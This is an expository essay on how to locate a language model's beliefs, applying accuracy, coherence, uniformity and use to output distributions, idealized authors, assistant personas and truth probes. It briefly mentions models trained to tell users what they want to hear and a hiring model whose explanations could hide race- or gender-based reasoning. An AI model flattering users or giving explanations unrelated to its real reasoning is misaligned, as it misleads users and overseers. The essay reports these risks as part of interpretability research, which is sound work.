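# Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as tests of where a language model's beliefs lie

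## Four places where a language model's beliefs might be

A large language model is a neural network that estimates what comes next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People talk about what an assistant knows or thinks, and researchers publish figures for how confident it is, but it is unclear which part of the system a belief would belong to. It could belong to the network's output probabilities, to an ideal author whose writing those probabilities partly describe, to the character that answers in the chat window, or to a pattern of activity inside the network. Each could imply a different belief about the same plain matter of fact.

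*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for judging whether an internal representation in a language model should count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Applying these standards to an output distribution or a character extends the proposal, and some of them fit those candidates awkwardly.

### From text to probabilities

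Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both animals and sport, but if "baseball" occurs earlier in the text, attention can remove the animal features. The numbers the layers produce for a particular text are called the model's activations.

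The model uses the last layer's vector for the last token to compute the next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write text, software draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

Developers train these models in two phases. In pre-training, they have the network predict the next token in a passage, then adjust its parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model. The procedure never checks whether the passages are true. In post-training, developers train the base model further, on example conversations or on feedback, until it behaves as an assistant. In one widespread method, the model produces several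 answers to a prompt, people rate them, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein say that such methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear, which is not always the truth.

### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It is not a belief about chances. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, point out that someone can believe very strongly that Paris is in France without holding any view about the probability that it is. A belief held with high credence also takes more contrary evidence to give up.

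Calibration is one of two common ways to grade credences against the facts. Credences are well calibrated when they match how often the claims turn out true, so that 80 percent of the claims given a probability of 80 percent are true. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. If half the claims on a list are true, a model that gives every claim a probability of 50 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help separate the true claims from the false ones.

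The Brier score is the squared distance between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is false. Someone who holds that credence should expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 from reporting it. Reporting 1 instead would give an expected score of 0.20, and reporting 0.5 would give 0.25. Reporting your actual credence always gives the best expected score, so experimenters can pay people by their Brier score to encourage honest reports. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works on a language model, which cannot receive the payment and might not care about money if it could. Researchers can still use the score to grade a model's credences, once someone has decided which numbers those are.

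### Why the probability of a word is not yet a credence

Hofweber and colleagues see two obstacles to finding a model's credences in its next-token distribution, which is the obvious place to look because it already consists of probabilities. The first is that these probabilities attach to tokens rather than to whole propositions, as credences do. The second is that they measure how likely a token is to appear in a text, not how strongly anyone believes something.

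The gap between tokens and propositions is fairly easy to bridge. Hofweber and colleagues suggest asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the probability of assent with the probability of dissent, leaving out every other reply:

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

In practice, "yes" and "no" can stand in for all the ways of agreeing and disagreeing, so the probability of "yes" provides a number for any proposition that can be put as a question. That number is not by itself a belief, because it is still an estimate of what somebody would write after the question. People write falsehoods, jokes and fiction, so a base model that gave no probability to false sentences would predict its training text worse.

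*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes two prompts given to a version of GPT-3. In both, a character called Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model continued with the prediction that the two would fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the bowling ball would land first, then added that this was wrong. Both continuations are good predictions of text, but inferring the model's belief about gravity from Pat's predictions alone would give opposite results for the two prompts.

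Hofweber and colleagues go further and argue that a base model does not generally have beliefs, though post-training that rewards truthfulness might give it some. On their account, a belief is defective if it is false, but the standard for a base model's states is how well they help to predict the training text, and a false but convenient picture of the world would meet that standard. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the step from what a system was trained for to how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps. The disagreement is partly about what "belief" should mean. The purpose of the training matters if a belief is a state whose function is to be true. If a belief is instead a state that tracks the truth and guides output, we can only find out whether a model has beliefs by examining it, and a base model can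 be examined as readily as any other.

### A mixture of authors

There is a natural way to make sense of a system that predicts physicists and novices equally well. Treat its training text as the work of many authors, each with their own beliefs, and treat the model's distribution as an average over them:

P(text) = Σₐ wₐ · P(text | a)

Here a is an author, P(text | a) is the probability that this author would write the text, and wₐ is the author's weight, the share of writing that comes from authors of that sort. "Author" is a loose term. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the same formula with an integral over a speaker's state, which includes emotions and goals as well as beliefs.

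A prompt changes the weights. Authors who would probably have written the prompt gain weight and the others lose it, in line with Bayes' rule:

P(a | prompt) = wₐ · P(prompt | a) / Σ_b w_b · P(prompt | b)

The prediction for the next token is then the average of what each author would write next, with these new weights.

Suppose the question is whether a bowling ball and a leaf dropped together in a vacuum chamber land at the same time, which they do. In this example, which uses invented numbers, physics writers make up 20 percent of the mixture and answer "yes" 95 percent of the time, while everyone else answers "yes" 45 percent of the time. Without other context, the mixture gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.55. If the question follows a paragraph that a physics writer is twenty times as likely to have written as anyone else, the physics writers' weight rises from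 0.2 to about 0.83, and the probability of "yes" rises to about 0.87. The paragraph can have this effect without mentioning falling objects, because it changes the estimate of who is writing.

Several people arrived at this picture at about the same time. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus described language models as simulators, which can run any number of characters without being any of them. Andreas tested the idea in a small experiment the same year. He invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 unsigned articles. Of the articles the network generated, 31 percent fitted the first kind of author, 33 percent fitted the second, and 36 percent fitted only the authors who believed everything. A simple classifier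 identified the kind of author from the network's activations halfway through an article with 98 percent accuracy. Andreas designed the corpus as a mixture, and he grants that real models infer their authors much less cleanly. He nonetheless concludes that we should not expect a model of a corpus whose authors disagree to hold any belief as a whole, and that only the individual authors it models in context have beliefs.

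Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied the picture to dialogue using the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks with it, but a chat model given the same instruction may not have picked one and may only be producing answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A model that writes private notes before it answers can avoid this by recording an object there. Shanahan and colleagues think of the model's character in the same way, as a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

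All of this is an interpretation. Shanahan and colleagues offer it as a vocabulary and take no stance on whether the characters exist as separate representations inside the network. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses the same Bayesian weights for a mixture of problem-solving strategies, and it applies the equation to the distribution that training aims at, not to the circuits a model learns.

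The behaviour of real models fits this account reasonably well. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on human dialogue. Human text was about as predictable to the base models as their own output, as expected if they approximate the spread of human writers. The post-trained versions predicted their own output very well and human text much less well. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) looked at the reweighting itself by feeding a model text in a character's voice under a prompt that described only a helpful assistant. The model assigned much lower probabilities to the opening tokens than it did under the character's own prompt, but the gap mostly closed over several dozen tokens. Shifting weights would produce this pattern, but any predictor that picks up a style from context would probably behave in much the same way.

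### The four candidates

The raw mixture is the base model's next-token distribution, read as a weighted average over authors. Its credence in a proposition is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For the bowling ball and the leaf, this was 0.55. Because the weights depend on the prompt, the credence belongs to an instance, meaning a model together with a particular text in its context window. It also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that only the temperature used in training, usually 1, could plausibly reveal a model's own credences.

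The idealized author is a truthful, well-informed author. The mixture is conditioned on this author, so the estimate is what the model predicts they would write, rather than an average over everyone. For the bowling ball and the leaf, the answer might be 0.99, a little above the physics writers' 0.95, since even they sometimes slip or simplify. The training text need not include any such author, so this candidate relies on the model having learned what separates truthful writing from the rest. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) cites work by Joshi and colleagues that gives this some support. Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that training text clusters by the kind of agent that produced it, and that a model that infers the agent also adopts that agent's habits of truth or falsehood.

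The assistant persona is the character that a post-trained model presents by default in conversation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, consider it safer to ascribe beliefs to this character than to the network behind it, much as readers ascribe beliefs to people in a novel. Kang and colleagues say that after post-training, the personality behind the text depends much less on the prompt. It is less clear how to extract a credence from the persona. Keeling and Street distinguish asking for a stated confidence, counting the answers over many runs, and comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false". These methods can disagree. For example, the persona might claim to be 90 percent sure that the ball and the leaf land together and still answer "yes" in all of a hundred runs.

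A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations instead of its output. To train one, researchers run many true and false statements through the model, record the activations at some layer, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe receives only the activations, not the statement, and Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to judging from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. In the simplest case, the true and false statements separate along a single line through the space of activations, called a truth direction. Suppose the probe gives 0.7 for the statement about the ball and the leaf. The model may be unsure about vacuum chambers. Or the probe may have learned to detect something that merely correlated with truth in its training statements, such as being widely believed, in which case 0.7 would measure how widely people believe the statement.

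## What the four standards require

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their standards for a researcher who has a probe and a pattern of activations and wants to know whether the pattern is a belief or only resembles one. They judge a candidate by how far it functions as a belief inside the model and by how useful it is to people studying the model. A state that functioned fully as a belief, but that nobody could find or read, would not qualify. Each standard comes in degrees, and the better a candidate meets them, the more sense it makes to call it a belief. If nothing in a language model meets the standards well enough, Herrmann and Levinstein think it would probably not help to speak of the model's beliefs.

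### Why they look inside the model

Economists and philosophers usually infer people's beliefs from their actions. They can learn whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. Decision theory generalizes this idea with representation theorems. These show that if a person's preferences among gambles are orderly enough, the person chooses as if maximizing expected value under some set of credences, and a theorist can recover those credences from the preferences.

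Herrmann and Levinstein think this route is mostly closed for language models. Bets fail for the same reason as payment by Brier score, and it is not clear that a model has preferences. Its behaviour is also limited, since it only outputs probabilities over tokens. But with a model, unlike with a person, researchers can read every activation and weight, change one in the middle of a computation and see what happens to the output, then start again with a model that retains nothing from the last trial.

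They propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and then uses the tag along with other information to determine what it writes. They base this proposal on which evidence is plentiful and which is scarce. They don't claim that belief requires such a tag, since people successfully attributed beliefs to one another long before anyone could examine a brain.

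Suppose a company uses a model to interview job candidates, recommend whom to hire and explain its recommendations. The explanations could be sensible but unrelated to how the model reached its decisions, which might have depended on race or gender. Someone who saw only the text would have no good way to find out.

### Accuracy

A candidate is accurate if it is right about matters we expect the model to know about. If it assigns plain belief or disbelief, most of its verdicts on these matters should be correct. If it assigns credences, they should do well on the Brier score or a similar scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that researchers might also include claims nobody could know, such as "The Milky Way has an even number of stars", to check that the candidate represents suitable uncertainty.

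The standards include accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to be part of the reason language models perform well at many tasks. If a candidate is usually wrong and its errors make no difference to performance, something else must explain the model's success, and calling the candidate a belief adds nothing to the explanation.

The accuracy standard resembles the principle of charity, which the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed to explain how anyone could interpret a stranger. Suppose a speaker of an unknown language utters the same sentence whenever it rains. She might mean that it is raining and always be right, or mean that it is dry and always be wrong. Davidson starts by assuming that she is mostly right about obvious things, such as the weather and the chairs in the room, though she may still be wrong about harder subjects, such as monetary policy. A researcher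 with a truth direction has a similar problem, because either end of the direction could stand for "true". Assuming that the model is mostly right about easy questions lets the researcher decide which end to label "true".

Herrmann and Levinstein require beliefs to be true rather than reasonable mainly because reasonableness is hard to test, though they concede it may be the more attractive standard philosophically. People can hold false beliefs for good reasons, and so could a model. Its evidence is its training text and its prompt, and developers control both, so they could deceive it as thoroughly as Descartes's demon. A model trained on an encyclopedia in which penguins fly would be reasonable to believe that they do. Anyone can look up whether penguins fly, but it is much harder to say which falsehoods a reader of most of the internet ought to believe. Herrmann and Levinstein add that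 success depends on beliefs being true, and merely reasonable ones don't explain it.

Lewis's version of charity is closer to reasonableness, the standard Herrmann and Levinstein reject. He would attribute to a subject the errors "we think we would have made" with the same evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that reasonableness might suit models trained on curated or synthetic text. But ordinary text is also misleading on some subjects, and a model that had absorbed a popular misconception from it would look inaccurate but reasonable. Herrmann and Levinstein reduce this problem by requiring accuracy only on suitable questions. Once a method works on true beliefs, they would use it to look for systematically false ones.

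This restriction is also why accuracy is not enough. The test questions need settled answers, which excludes whether humans have free will, whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, and most of the other questions we would like to ask a model. Among the questions that remain, truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and a probe that detected one of these instead would score just as well. Early probes did well on plain statements, but something as simple as adding "not" made their accuracy collapse.

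### Coherence

Coherence has two parts, consistency and richness. A consistent set of plain beliefs has no contradictions, or few of them, and a consistent set of credences obeys the rules of probability. For any claims A and B, these rules include:

P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Richness means that the method also returns a value for logical combinations of the sentences it covers. If it works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author", it should also work on the two joined by "and". Without richness, a method could avoid contradictions by covering only unrelated simple sentences.

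Herrmann and Levinstein extend the requirement to paraphrases. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same arrangement, although no rule about "and", "or" and "not" connects them. A method should give both sentences the same value, because a difference would reflect their wording.

Part of the case for coherence is theoretical. Many arguments conclude that rational credences obey the probability rules, and one of them, by the philosopher James Joyce, is about accuracy. A model might have a credence of 0.7 that the bowling ball and the leaf land together and 0.5 that they don't, which add up to 1.2. If the two do land together, the Brier scores total (1 − 0.7)² + 0.5² = 0.34, and if they don't, the total is 0.7² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.74. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would give 0.32 and 0.72. Lower scores are better, so the coherent pair is more accurate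 whatever happens. It would be strange for a state that is supposed to explain why a model succeeds to be needlessly inaccurate in this way.

Coherence also helps us measure and interpret a model's beliefs. When a method finds that a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, we want to infer that the model strongly disbelieves that Paris is not in France. And if a model accepted "seven is larger than two" but rejected "two is smaller than or equal to seven", we wouldn't know what it believed about the numbers. Davidson goes further and holds that isolated attitudes that don't fit together are not beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for rough coherence, since people don't manage more than that either.

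Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent candidate's credences in "even" and "odd" should still add to 1. But many things other than belief are coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein cite, among other examples, truth in some other possible world. A complete and consistent fiction satisfies every rule of logic, so no test of coherence could distinguish a model's beliefs from its representation of such a fiction.

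Another of their examples, what most Westerners believe, is coherent only up to a point. If 60 percent of people believe A and 60 percent believe B, as few as 20 percent may believe both, so each claim can have majority support even when the combination does not. A thorough test of combinations might detect this, but they expect many structures other than belief to pass the approximate tests that researchers can run, even over a wider range of sentences.

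### Uniformity

Uniformity requires that the same way of reading a candidate work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. A probe that worked only for numbers would fail. So would a model that stored truth along the same line for every subject but reversed the direction for some of them, because a researcher would need a different rule for reading each group. Models could range from having one direction at one layer that represents the truth of every sentence to having no consistent direction even within a narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to be somewhere in between, and they mention weak evidence that truth directions differ even between closely related kinds of statement.

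Uniformity is attractive because researchers have to train and check a probe on questions with known answers, but want to use it on open ones. If a probe works in the same way on statements about cities, numbers and animals, there is some reason to trust it on statements about free will. This is still an extrapolation, because nobody can directly check the probe on a subject without known answers.

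Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is a pragmatic requirement. A model could track truth in a different way for each subject. They would grant that such a model has beliefs in some sense, but not that it has a single belief-like representation. The model would also be very hard to work with.

What counts as uniform also depends on the available tools. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that probes for logically more complex sentences worked better at later layers, possibly because the model evaluates A and B separately before it evaluates "A and B". A researcher who reads only one layer would find the truth signal in some sentences and not others. A researcher with a good theory of which layer to read for each sentence would count the same signal as highly uniform. A single method must still work everywhere, but it can become more sophisticated, so a model could come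 to meet the standard without changing. This would be odd in a condition for having beliefs, but less so in a condition for being able to measure them, which is closer to what the standards are meant to be.

Uniformity would achieve little alone. A direction that tracked how familiar a sentence sounds might work equally well for cities, numbers and animals.

### Use

A probe can find information that the model does not use. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this problem in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* with Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to continue games of Othello from lists of moves, without describing the board or the rules. From the network's activations, their probes could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. The probes could have succeeded even if the network had no representation of the board, because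 the activations might have preserved just the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could have learned the rules and worked out the position from that list. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations to change what was on a square. The network's predicted moves changed accordingly, which is good evidence that it relied on the representation they had found.

The use standard requires that the model tend to use the candidate representation of truth to decide what to output, and use it as one uses a belief. In an example of Herrmann and Levinstein's, a prompt says that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true should recommend the umbrella. If a researcher changes that representation towards false, the model should recommend the newspaper, the next best option. If the model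 replied with gibberish, its output would also have changed, but this would not suggest that the researcher had altered a belief.

In a simpler experiment, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true, edited the activations that supposedly encoded truth, and looked at the probabilities of "True" and "False". This tests only the task of reporting truth, so a state that did nothing except choose between those two words could pass.

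A broader test is difficult because a belief's effects depend on context. An honest speaker can use a true belief to inform people, while a liar can use it to mislead them, so the same belief can produce opposite sentences. Grammar is much easier to test. If researchers edit a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". Testing for belief would require understanding much more of what the model is doing, and Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that no comprehensive test exists. The grammatical example also shows that use alone is not enough, since the model uses its representation of plural nouns but nobody would call it a belief.

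The philosopher Jacqueline Harding had already proposed conditions for saying that a probe has found a representation of a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. The pattern of activations must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in the right way for its task, and it must in principle be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein match her information condition to accuracy and her use condition to their own use condition. They consider a separate misrepresentation condition redundant because a false sentence can obviously be tagged as true, and switching the tags is part of the test for use. Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart in her account. The truth of a sentence constrains the truth of its negation and of every longer sentence built from it, whereas a noun's grammatical number has no comparable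 connections.

### Beliefs over time

We also expect people's beliefs to be fairly stable from one day to the next, and to change in sensible ways when they learn something. On the standard Bayesian account, if E is the strongest thing someone learns, their new credence in p should equal their old credence in p given E:

P₁(p) = P₀(p | E)

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards don't include requirements on how beliefs should change over time. Philosophers agree less about these than about requirements at a single moment. Some hold that people should plan to update in a particular way but aren't irrational if they then fail to. Researchers also had no sophisticated way to use probes to compare a model's beliefs at different times. It isn't obvious how stable a model's beliefs should be during training, when its weights are changing. Within a conversation, it may be more reasonable to expect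 some of a model's beliefs to stay the same when it gets new information, but Herrmann and Levinstein leave that question open.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the strength of a belief from its stability. A model could give one claim a credence of 0.95 and abandon it after an irrelevant paragraph, but keep another at 0.8 throughout. If both claims were true, the four standards would favour the first belief when applied at a single moment. This matters for any candidate that depends heavily on its prompt.

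### The case for starting with behaviour

Interpretationists think we don't need to look inside a system to tell what it believes. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the version that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend, on which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. A good attribution is accurate, covers a lot of behaviour and is simple enough to work with. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy and the model later leaves the nuts out of a recipe. An interpretationist can say that the model formed a belief about the allergy and acted on it. Someone who thinks that beliefs are representations might agree, but would also look for an internal state with that content that played a part in the processing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held an interpretationist view. In a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing*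 (2025), he says that anything we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

Interpretationists need something like accuracy and coherence too. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home may believe that it will stay dry, or may believe that it will rain and want to get wet. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that we can explain any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. An explanation is useful only if we hold it to some standard of what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about uniformity and the internal version of use. An interpretationist would accept that a model had beliefs even if it tracked truth with a different mechanism for every subject, provided that its behaviour was coherent.

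Herrmann and Levinstein's claim that models offer little behaviour to interpret is also dated. In 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a task into parts, write and test code across many files, and revise their plans when something fails. It is natural to explain this behaviour by beliefs about the code and a desire to satisfy the user. Goldstein and Levinstein still regard it as an open question whether that explanation is right, because agents get their goals from users, usually begin each session without memories, and may have a patchwork of tendencies from different stages of training rather than a unified set of desires.

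They see instability as potentially the most serious problem, since a small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One response is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is to say that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers don't always reflect its beliefs. A behavioural theorist can offer either explanation. Evidence about the model that didn't come from its answers would make it easier to choose between them.

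Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that the four standards don't separate belief from acceptance. To accept a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled for the purpose at hand, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent throughout a trial while privately doubting it. Acceptances can guide what we do, concern any subject and cohere to some degree, so a researcher might mistake one found by a probe for a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, because acceptance shifts with the practical stakes while belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe models across many kinds of conversation, with different tools and different amounts of accumulated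 text, rather than only study their parts in isolation.

They also worry that probes find whatever researchers decide to label. Probe results for Othello-GPT depended on whether researchers labelled squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". A truth probe's results may likewise depend on which concept researchers choose.

Herrmann and Levinstein can fairly reply to some of this that they never claimed internal evidence was the only kind, and Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods have a place. A researcher can also raise the stakes of being wrong, separately add contrary evidence, and record a probe's output each time. If the output changes with the evidence but not with the stakes, what the probe measures looks more like belief than acceptance. This experiment needs a carefully designed set of prompts, as Friedman and Duede say, but it doesn't require giving up on probes.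 Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) have applied all four standards to probes in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, so the internal programme is no longer only a proposal.

The objection about acceptance nonetheless reveals a gap in the standards. As written, they don't require a candidate to respond to evidence or to stay the same when the stakes change. A candidate could satisfy all four and still be something the model merely accepts for the length of a conversation. This is especially relevant to models that play characters.

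### Tests for a distribution, an author and a persona

Only the truth probe reads an internal representation, so the tests below for the other three candidates extend Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) offers a partial precedent. It describes a test of the accuracy and logical coherence of models' beliefs that uses only their answers to multiple-choice questions. It includes no test of uniformity or use, the two standards that are hardest to apply to the other three candidates.

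| Standard | Raw mixture | Idealized author | Assistant persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The credence from "yes" and "no" has a good Brier score on settled questions, under a neutral prompt | The same credence has a good score after text that signals a truthful, well-informed writer | Stated confidence, or the share of "yes" answers over many runs, has a good score |
| Coherence | Credences in a claim and its negation add up to about 1, and combinations and paraphrases fit | The same holds while the description of the author stays fixed | The same holds when each question comes in a new conversation |
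| Uniformity | One prompt and one form of question work in every subject | One description of the author works in every subject | One way of asking for confidence works in every subject |
| Use | The credence predicts what the model writes in other tasks that depend on the claim | The credence predicts what the model writes even when it is imitating somebody else | The persona's choices fit its credence and change when the credence changes |

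Accuracy is the easiest of the four standards to apply to a language model, but a bad score can be hard to interpret. If the raw mixture gives 0.55 for the bowling ball and the leaf, the model may not know the physics, or it may know the physics and be predicting people who don't. The idealized author is truthful and fully informed by definition, so it can't be wrong about settled matters. Testing its accuracy therefore measures how well the model can imitate such an author.

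Coherence tests have to compare answers to different questions, and each question changes the prompt. People who ask whether something is true may differ from people who ask whether it is false, so the weights in the mixture may shift between the two questions. The credences then belong to different instances, and it is debatable whether a mismatch between them is a contradiction. Asking everything in one conversation would avoid some of this, but the model could read its earlier answers and match them. Consistency is easy to achieve that way, so the test for the persona uses new conversations.

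Uniformity is a much weaker test for a model's outputs than for a probe. Finding with a probe that geography and arithmetic share a truth direction would be an interesting discovery. A shared format is guaranteed for outputs, because every answer has to be "yes" or "no", even if the network reaches its answers about cities and numbers by entirely separate routes. Uniformity then tests only whether the answers stay accurate and coherent from one subject to another without a new prompt for each. This is worth knowing, but it adds little to the standards of accuracy and coherence.

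Use is even harder to test. The raw mixture is the model's output distribution, so it makes no sense to ask whether the model uses it to produce that distribution. The best substitute is to ask whether the credence from one question predicts the output elsewhere. For example, if a model gives a high probability to "yes" when asked whether umbrellas keep people dry, we can check whether it also recommends the umbrella. For the idealized author, the informative cases are texts by someone else. The model that had Pat make the wrong prediction about the bowling ball then added that Pat was wrong, and a credence conditioned on a truthful author might predict where such corrections appear.

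The persona allows a more exact test. Wilder suggests that an agent's beliefs should summarize all its information about whatever it is uncertain of. Once we know the belief, knowing the truth as well should not help us to predict what the agent will do:

P(choice | credence, truth) = P(choice | credence)

Suppose a persona assigns 90 percent confidence to a set of claims, some true and some false. If it bets more often on the true ones in a game for points, it has information that its stated confidence leaves out. Wilder reports that strong models nearly meet conditions of this kind in simple decision tasks.

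Researchers can also intervene by changing what the persona reads. Friedman and Duede describe experiments by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. This fits the idea that the persona acts on what it says it believes. But the new text could have changed the statements and the choices separately. Researchers can test whether one state is responsible for both by editing an activation, but not by experimenting on the text alone.

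## The raw mixture of authors

Suppose many people hold a false belief about some matter, and a base model receives a yes-or-no question about it to which the true answer is "yes". Three kinds of author make up the mixture in this invented example. Informed authors write half of the relevant text and answer "yes" with probability 0.98. Folk authors, who mostly repeat the misconception, write 40 percent of it and answer "yes" with probability 0.3. Jokers write the other 10 percent and answer at random. The mixture's probability of "yes" is

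0.5 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.66

The weights change if a scholarly paragraph on an unrelated subject comes before the question. If an informed author is nine times as likely to write that paragraph as either a folk author or a joker, the weights become 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 by Bayes' rule, and the probability of "yes" rises to about 0.92.

The raw mixture's credence is the 0.66 obtained when the prompt reveals as little as possible about the author. This is an idealization, since even a bare question has a style and a subject, and both are clues to the author.

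### Accuracy and the average author

The probabilities in the example are assertion rates, the rates at which authors write "yes", and these can differ from what the authors believe. A joker may know the answer but hide it. If the jokers' credence were 0.98, the authors' average credence would be 0.71, but the model would still output 0.66. Grading the mixture with a Brier score means treating each assertion rate as a credence.

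| | Probability of "yes" | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Informed author | 0.98 | 0.0004 |
| Joker | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Folk author | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| Weighted average of the authors' scores | | 0.221 |
| Mixture | 0.66 | 0.116 |
| Mixture after the scholarly paragraph | 0.92 | 0.007 |

The mixture scores about half as badly as the average author and far worse than the informed one. Its advantage over the average author is no accident of the numbers. Let qₐ be author a's probability, q̄ the weighted average of these probabilities, and t the truth value. Write qₐ − t as (qₐ − q̄) + (q̄ − t), square it and average over the authors. The cross term disappears, because deviations from an average themselves average to zero, which leaves

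Σₐ wₐ (qₐ − t)² = (q̄ − t)² + Σₐ wₐ (qₐ − q̄)²

The left side is the authors' average score, the first term on the right is the mixture's score, and the last term measures how much the authors disagree. In the example, 0.2212 = 0.1156 + 0.1056. Since the last term can't be negative, the mixture's score is never worse than the authors' average, and it is better whenever the authors differ. More generally, if a function is convex, meaning its graph curves upward like a bowl, its value at the average of several inputs is never higher than the average of its values at those inputs.

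The mixture beats the average author whatever the true answer is, so the result shows only that the authors disagree. If the true answer were "no", the mixture would score a poor 0.436 and the average author 0.541, and the gap would still be 0.1056.

The mixture also can't beat its best author on a single question, but it can over many questions. Suppose a physicist and a historian each assign true claims a probability of 0.9 in their own field and 0.5 in the other's. Each has an average score of 0.13 across the two fields, where lower is better. An equal mixture of them assigns every true claim 0.7 and scores 0.09. Someone who knew both subjects well enough to assign 0.9 throughout would score 0.01.

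The model gives 0.92 after a paragraph that contains no evidence on the matter, so the network already contained the information when the model gave 0.66. The raw mixture diluted that information with predictions of people who lack it. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only where we expect the model to contain the answer, and their requirement therefore still applies to the 0.66.

### Calibration of meanings

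Real base models do better on ordinary questions than this example might suggest. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested base and post-trained models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on trivia, difficult factual questions, school mathematics and competition mathematics. For each question, they drew 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches how often the most common answer is right. For example, among questions where its confidence is 70 percent, that answer should be right 70 percent of the time.

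In more than 650 experiments, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, although nobody had trained them to be. This included models with under a billion parameters, and answering in a word or a full sentence made little difference.

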